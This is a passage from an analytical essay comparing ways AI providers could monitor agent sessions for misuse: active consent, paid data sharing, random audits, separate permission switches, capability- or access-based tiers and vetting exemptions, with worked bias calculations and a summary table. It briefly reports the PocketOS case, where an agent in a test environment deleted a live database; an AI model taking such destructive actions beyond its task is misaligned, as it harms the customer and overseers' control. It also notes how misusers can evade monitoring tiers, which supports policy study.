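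A question requires an active choice only if people cannot dismiss it. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had American volunteers install a browser extension that showed them randomly assigned cookie banners for a week. With a neutral banner, people accepted all cookies 61% of the time in ordinary browsing. The next most common response was to close the banner without choosing. Most American websites treat this as acceptance, but 52.2% of participants believed that it rejected cookies.

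Asking repeatedly also takes people's time. Each neutral banner took 7.34 seconds on average. Farronato and colleagues valued this time at about $4 a week for someone visiting 53 sites. They estimated that one choice in the browser, applied to every site, would leave people better off than the best banner. Developers who use several agents would probably also prefer to answer once, in a setting that all their tools could read.

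Active choice can reduce consent bias, but high participation doesn't guarantee that it will. In the earlier example of a million sessions, careful users account for a quarter of sessions and have a misbehaviour rate of 1%, while everyone else has a rate of 3%. If 50% of careful users and 65% of the others consent, the provider sees 61% of sessions and measures a rate of 2.59%, close to the true 2.5%. If 20% of careful users and 75% of the others consent, it sees the same number of sessions but measures 2.84%.

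Carroll and colleagues also built a model of when to require a choice. In the model, active choice works best when people want very different things and tend to procrastinate, while a default works better when whoever sets it knows more than the people choosing. Both conditions could apply to monitoring, since a hobbyist and a hospital programmer have very different code to protect but may not know what a monitor can detect. However, the model assumes a well-meaning planner, and a provider that profits from the data isn't one. The model also counts only the welfare of the person choosing, so it can't be used to decide how to protect outsiders from a competent misuser, who would decline monitoring if asked.

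### Paying people to share

Several companies already reward customers for sharing data. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some organisations that share their API traffic get up to 1 million free tokens (units of text) a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones. Customers in lower usage tiers get a quarter of that. OpenRouter gives a 1% discount to customers who let it use their prompts and responses to improve its product. A company spending $2,000 a month would save $20, which probably wouldn't cover the legal fees for reviewing the terms.

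JetBrains, which makes programming tools, offered some companies free subscriptions in exchange for detailed data such as edit history, terminal use and prompts. JetBrains also announced in *Better AI Depends on Better Data* (2025) that it would turn on this sharing by default for individuals with free non-commercial licences, who in effect exchange their data for the product unless they opt out. After users objected, it postponed the change and simplified the opt-out.

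In June 2025, Anthropic offered a larger discount, 30%, to organisations that shared their Claude Code sessions through its Development Partner Program. The discount lasted until 31 July, or until the organisation left the programme if that was sooner. The programme's current terms don't mention a discount. Organisations can stop sharing, but they can't withdraw sessions they have already shared, which Anthropic keeps for up to two years.

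These offers leave out some of the customers whose data would be most useful for correcting consent bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both bar accounts with zero data retention (ZDR) from sharing, and OpenAI also bars Enterprise customers from sharing API traffic. A bank with ZDR that wanted to share some harmless sessions would first have to give up ZDR, at least for that work. OpenAI's free tokens don't cover tool use, so they may attract ordinary text requests more than agents' sessions.

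Higher payments can raise participation and still make the sample less representative. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) examined a Norwegian survey about work during the Covid lockdown. Statistics Norway drew a random sample of adults, randomly varied the payment for taking part, and linked the answers to official records. The extra people attracted by higher payments differed even more from nonparticipants than the original participants did. Weighting by known traits did little to correct the differences.

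Reminder emails changed the mix of participants in the opposite direction from payment. Dutz and colleagues' explanation is that payment can persuade people who saw the invitation and declined, while a reminder reaches people who never saw it. A discount may therefore attract developers who considered sharing and refused, but have little effect on those who never open the settings page.

Randomly varying the reward can at least reveal bias. Suppose a provider offers half its users a 1% discount and the other half 10%. In the first group, 4% of sessions come from people who share, with a misbehaviour rate of 1.75%. In the second, the figures are 10% and 2.1%. The extra sessions from people who joined only for the larger discount must then have a rate of about 2.3%:

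(10 × 2.1 − 4 × 1.75) / 6 ≈ 2.3

With half a million sessions in each group, chance would rarely produce such a gap, so the provider would know that willingness to share is related to misbehaviour. It couldn't safely assume that the trend extends to everyone who refused both offers, because people who hold out may differ in another way, as they did in Norway. Free tokens would also distort the comparison if they led people to run longer or riskier sessions.

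Large rewards for sharing data can make customers less free to refuse. Lin and Strulov-Shlain report that Meta charged European users €12.99 to use its platform without sharing data, and that 317 of 431 leading German publishers' sites offered a choice between paying and being tracked. With a 30% discount for sharing, customers who refuse pay about 43% more than those who share. That difference may not matter to a large company, but a freelancer might feel unable to refuse.

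### Auditing a random sample

A provider could also leave monitoring voluntary and audit a small random sample of all sessions, including those of people who refused monitoring. It would remove the account's identity from each selected session, have an automated judge check the session for misbehaviour, and then delete the text. The provider would use the results only to calculate the rate of misbehaviour.

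With a true rate *p* and *n* audited sessions, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 2.5% and 10,000 sessions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975/10,000), or about 0.3 percentage points. The audit would find about 250 cases and usually give a rate between 2.2% and 2.8%. That is precise enough to show that the volunteers' rate of 1.75% in the earlier opt-in example is too low, even though the volunteers supplied eight times as many sessions.

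The table shows how precision and intrusion depend on audit size. It assumes a million sessions a week, 20 per user.

| Sessions audited in one week | 95% margin, in percentage points | Chance that a given user has at least one session audited |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 18% |
| 40,000 | 0.15 | 56% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 88% |

An audit of 1,000 sessions would be too small to distinguish 1.75% from 2.5% reliably. If the provider audited 10,000 sessions every two months, it would read about one session per user each year, out of roughly 1,000. Clustering by user wouldn't widen the margin of error for the audited week, because the provider would sample individual sessions at random instead of sampling users.

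The comparison could still be useful even though the judge would make mistakes. Suppose the judge catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions. The rate would then be about 3% in the audit and 2.4% in the volunteers' data. Both figures are wrong, but they still differ by about 0.6 points, and the provider could correct both if it knew the judge's error rates. This works only if those error rates are the same in both groups.

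The audit also gives the provider the true rate it needs to measure consent bias with Meng's formula. Between audits, the provider could correct the volunteers' rate by multiplying it by 2.5/1.75, or about 1.43. If the volunteers' rate later rose to 2.1%, the corrected estimate would be 3%. The provider would need to repeat the audit periodically because the mix of volunteers could change.

OpenRouter probably has the nearest existing practice among AI companies. It samples a small number of prompts, including some from customers who haven't agreed to share them, and has a model sort them into categories. It stores the categories of those customers' prompts anonymously. OpenRouter uses the results for reports and model rankings, not to measure misbehaviour, but its practice shows that a company can take a small sample without keeping a link to the account.

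Taking the account's name off a coding session wouldn't make the session anonymous, since the code itself can identify people. Letting only software read the sessions would reduce how much people see, but people would still have to read some of them to check the software's judgments. Removing identity would also make it harder to respond to threats. If the audit found an attack in progress, the provider couldn't close the account or warn the target's other suppliers unless it had kept a way to trace the session.

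An audit of this size would also have only about a 10% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. It would still be biased if it left out ZDR customers. To include them, the provider would have to run the judge while a request was in progress, or in storage that the customer holds.

An audit asks much less of each person than full monitoring, but it doesn't give them a choice.

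### Separate switches for separate permissions

When a single setting covers every use of their data, people who object to one use must also refuse others they might accept. GitHub created this problem when it extended an existing setting for product improvement to cover model training. Separate settings let customers allow one use and refuse another.

OpenAI's API has separate switches for feedback, for evaluation and fine-tuning data, and for ordinary inputs and outputs. All are off by default, and customers can turn them on for selected projects only. OpenRouter separates logs that customers keep for themselves from data that OpenRouter may use. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a similar split for the Gemini API. By default, Google logs some calls for developers' own use. Developers can choose whether to share these logs, and Google keeps any logs for abuse monitoring separately.

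JetBrains has separate settings for anonymous usage statistics and detailed code data. Employees can share the code data only if a company administrator also allows it. But according to JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice*, a company's decision to share applies to all its users, so employees may not be able to choose individually.

Even these systems lack a useful option, a switch to share data for safety measurement alone. The sharing programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and JetBrains all combine measuring or improving products with training models, much as Anthropic's 2025 consumer setting combined two purposes. A separate switch might attract some people who refuse to help train a model, though no company has published a test of this.

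Users also make more mistakes when there are more switches. Four yes-or-no settings have 16 combinations, and many people misunderstood what closing a single cookie banner did. Each switch also needs its own default, so a provider that separates the permissions must still choose between opt-in and opt-out for each one. It could reduce the confusion by describing each permission in one plain sentence and listing the data it has collected.

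### Rules that tighten with capability or access

A provider can require more monitoring for models that could do more damage. Anthropic, for example, requires 30-day data retention for its most capable models. Such a rule doesn't affect ordinary work on less capable models, and because Anthropic's applies on every cloud, customers can't avoid it by switching clouds.

It is hard to decide where the stricter tier should start. Anthropic applies it to models that are a substantial step up from earlier generations and would create more risk if misused. That definition leaves the company a lot of discretion. It also includes no test for removing a model, so the strict tier could keep growing even as equally capable models become freely available. A fixed threshold, such as success on a published set of hacking tasks, would be easier for customers to check but also easier for a developer to game.

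The risk an agent poses depends on its access as well as its capability. A modest model with the password to a live database can do more harm than a more capable one that can only read documentation. A provider could therefore base monitoring on access, with light checks for agents that only read files and full-session monitoring for those that can send emails or change production systems. Duration also matters. OpenAI argues that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions as models take on longer tasks.

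Suppose, hypothetically, that 5% of sessions involve powerful access and account for 60% of serious harm. Monitoring all of them would cover 60% of the harm while leaving the other 95% of sessions alone. This benefit depends on sorting sessions correctly. In the PocketOS case, the agent was working in a test environment when it deleted the live database, so a rule based on its assigned task would have wrongly put the session in the less strict tier. The provider would have to move a session to the stricter tier as soon as the agent obtained new access.

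Misusers can also choose the lighter tier, as the researcher who planned bird flu experiments did. Choosing it still limits what they can do, but it means that finding little misuse in the strict tier doesn't prove there is little elsewhere. Measured misuse rates won't be comparable between tiers either, unless the provider also takes a random sample from each.

### Vetting in place of content

Under an approved exemption, the provider gives up access to the customer's content in return for other assurances. The customer identifies itself, explains what it does, and accepts responsibility for its own users. Under OpenAI's exemption terms, this includes meeting any legal duties to moderate content and report violations. The provider can hold the customer accountable if something goes wrong, even though it can't read the customer's sessions.

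Vetting companies is better at keeping out dishonest companies than dishonest users. Suppose 1,000 honest companies and 10 dishonest ones apply for an exemption, and the provider rejects 50 of the honest ones and eight of the dishonest ones. It exempts 952 companies, only two of them dishonest. But if each of the 950 honest companies has 200 users, and one user in 10,000 misuses the system, the exemption also covers about 19 people who misuse it and whose employers were rightly approved. Stricter checks on the companies wouldn't find those people, so the provider would have to check whether each company monitors its own users, for instance by running test attacks with the company's permission.

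The risk grows when an exempt customer can pass its exemption on to its own customers, as some companies that build products on Claude can. Each time the exemption is passed on, the provider knows less about who is typing the request.

An exemption can cover only part of a customer's activity. On OpenAI's API, a hospital could keep ordinary logging for its public website and exempt only projects involving patient records. A provider could also require exempt customers to report weekly counts of confirmed misbehaviour. These counts would supply some of the data missing from the provider's measured rates, although customers might undercount failures that embarrass them.

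Vetting costs some people more than monitoring would. A journalist investigating a government, for example, may need anonymity more than protection from automated scanning.

### The designs compared

The table treats each design separately, but a provider could combine them. For example, it could ask every user for permission to keep content and use a small audit to correct the resulting rate.

| Design | Coverage of misusers | Accuracy of measured rates | Intrusion per user | Whether refusal is real |
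|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Low, because competent misusers say no | Usually better than opt-in if most people agree, but some bias may remain | One question, then monitoring only for those who agree | Yes, if the tool works equally well after a no |
| Paid opt-in | Low, apart from stolen accounts whose owners share | Uncertain, because payment can worsen bias, though random rewards can expose it | High for those who accept, none for others | Yes with a small reward, less so as the reward grows |
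| Random audit | Very low, and no way to act on accounts without identity | High for common behaviour, poor for rare events | About one session a year in the example | No |
| Separate switches | Depends on which checks users can refuse | Better only if more people agree to measurement | Limited to the uses each person accepts | Yes, for each permission with its own switch |
| Rules based on capability or access | High in the strict tier, but misusers can move to a lighter one | Good within the strict tier, weak across tiers | High for dangerous work, low for the rest | Only by using a weaker model or giving the agent less access |
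| Exemption in exchange for vetting | Depends on how well exempt customers monitor their users | Weak for exempt customers unless they report reliable counts | Less exposure of content, but no anonymity | Only for customers the provider approves |
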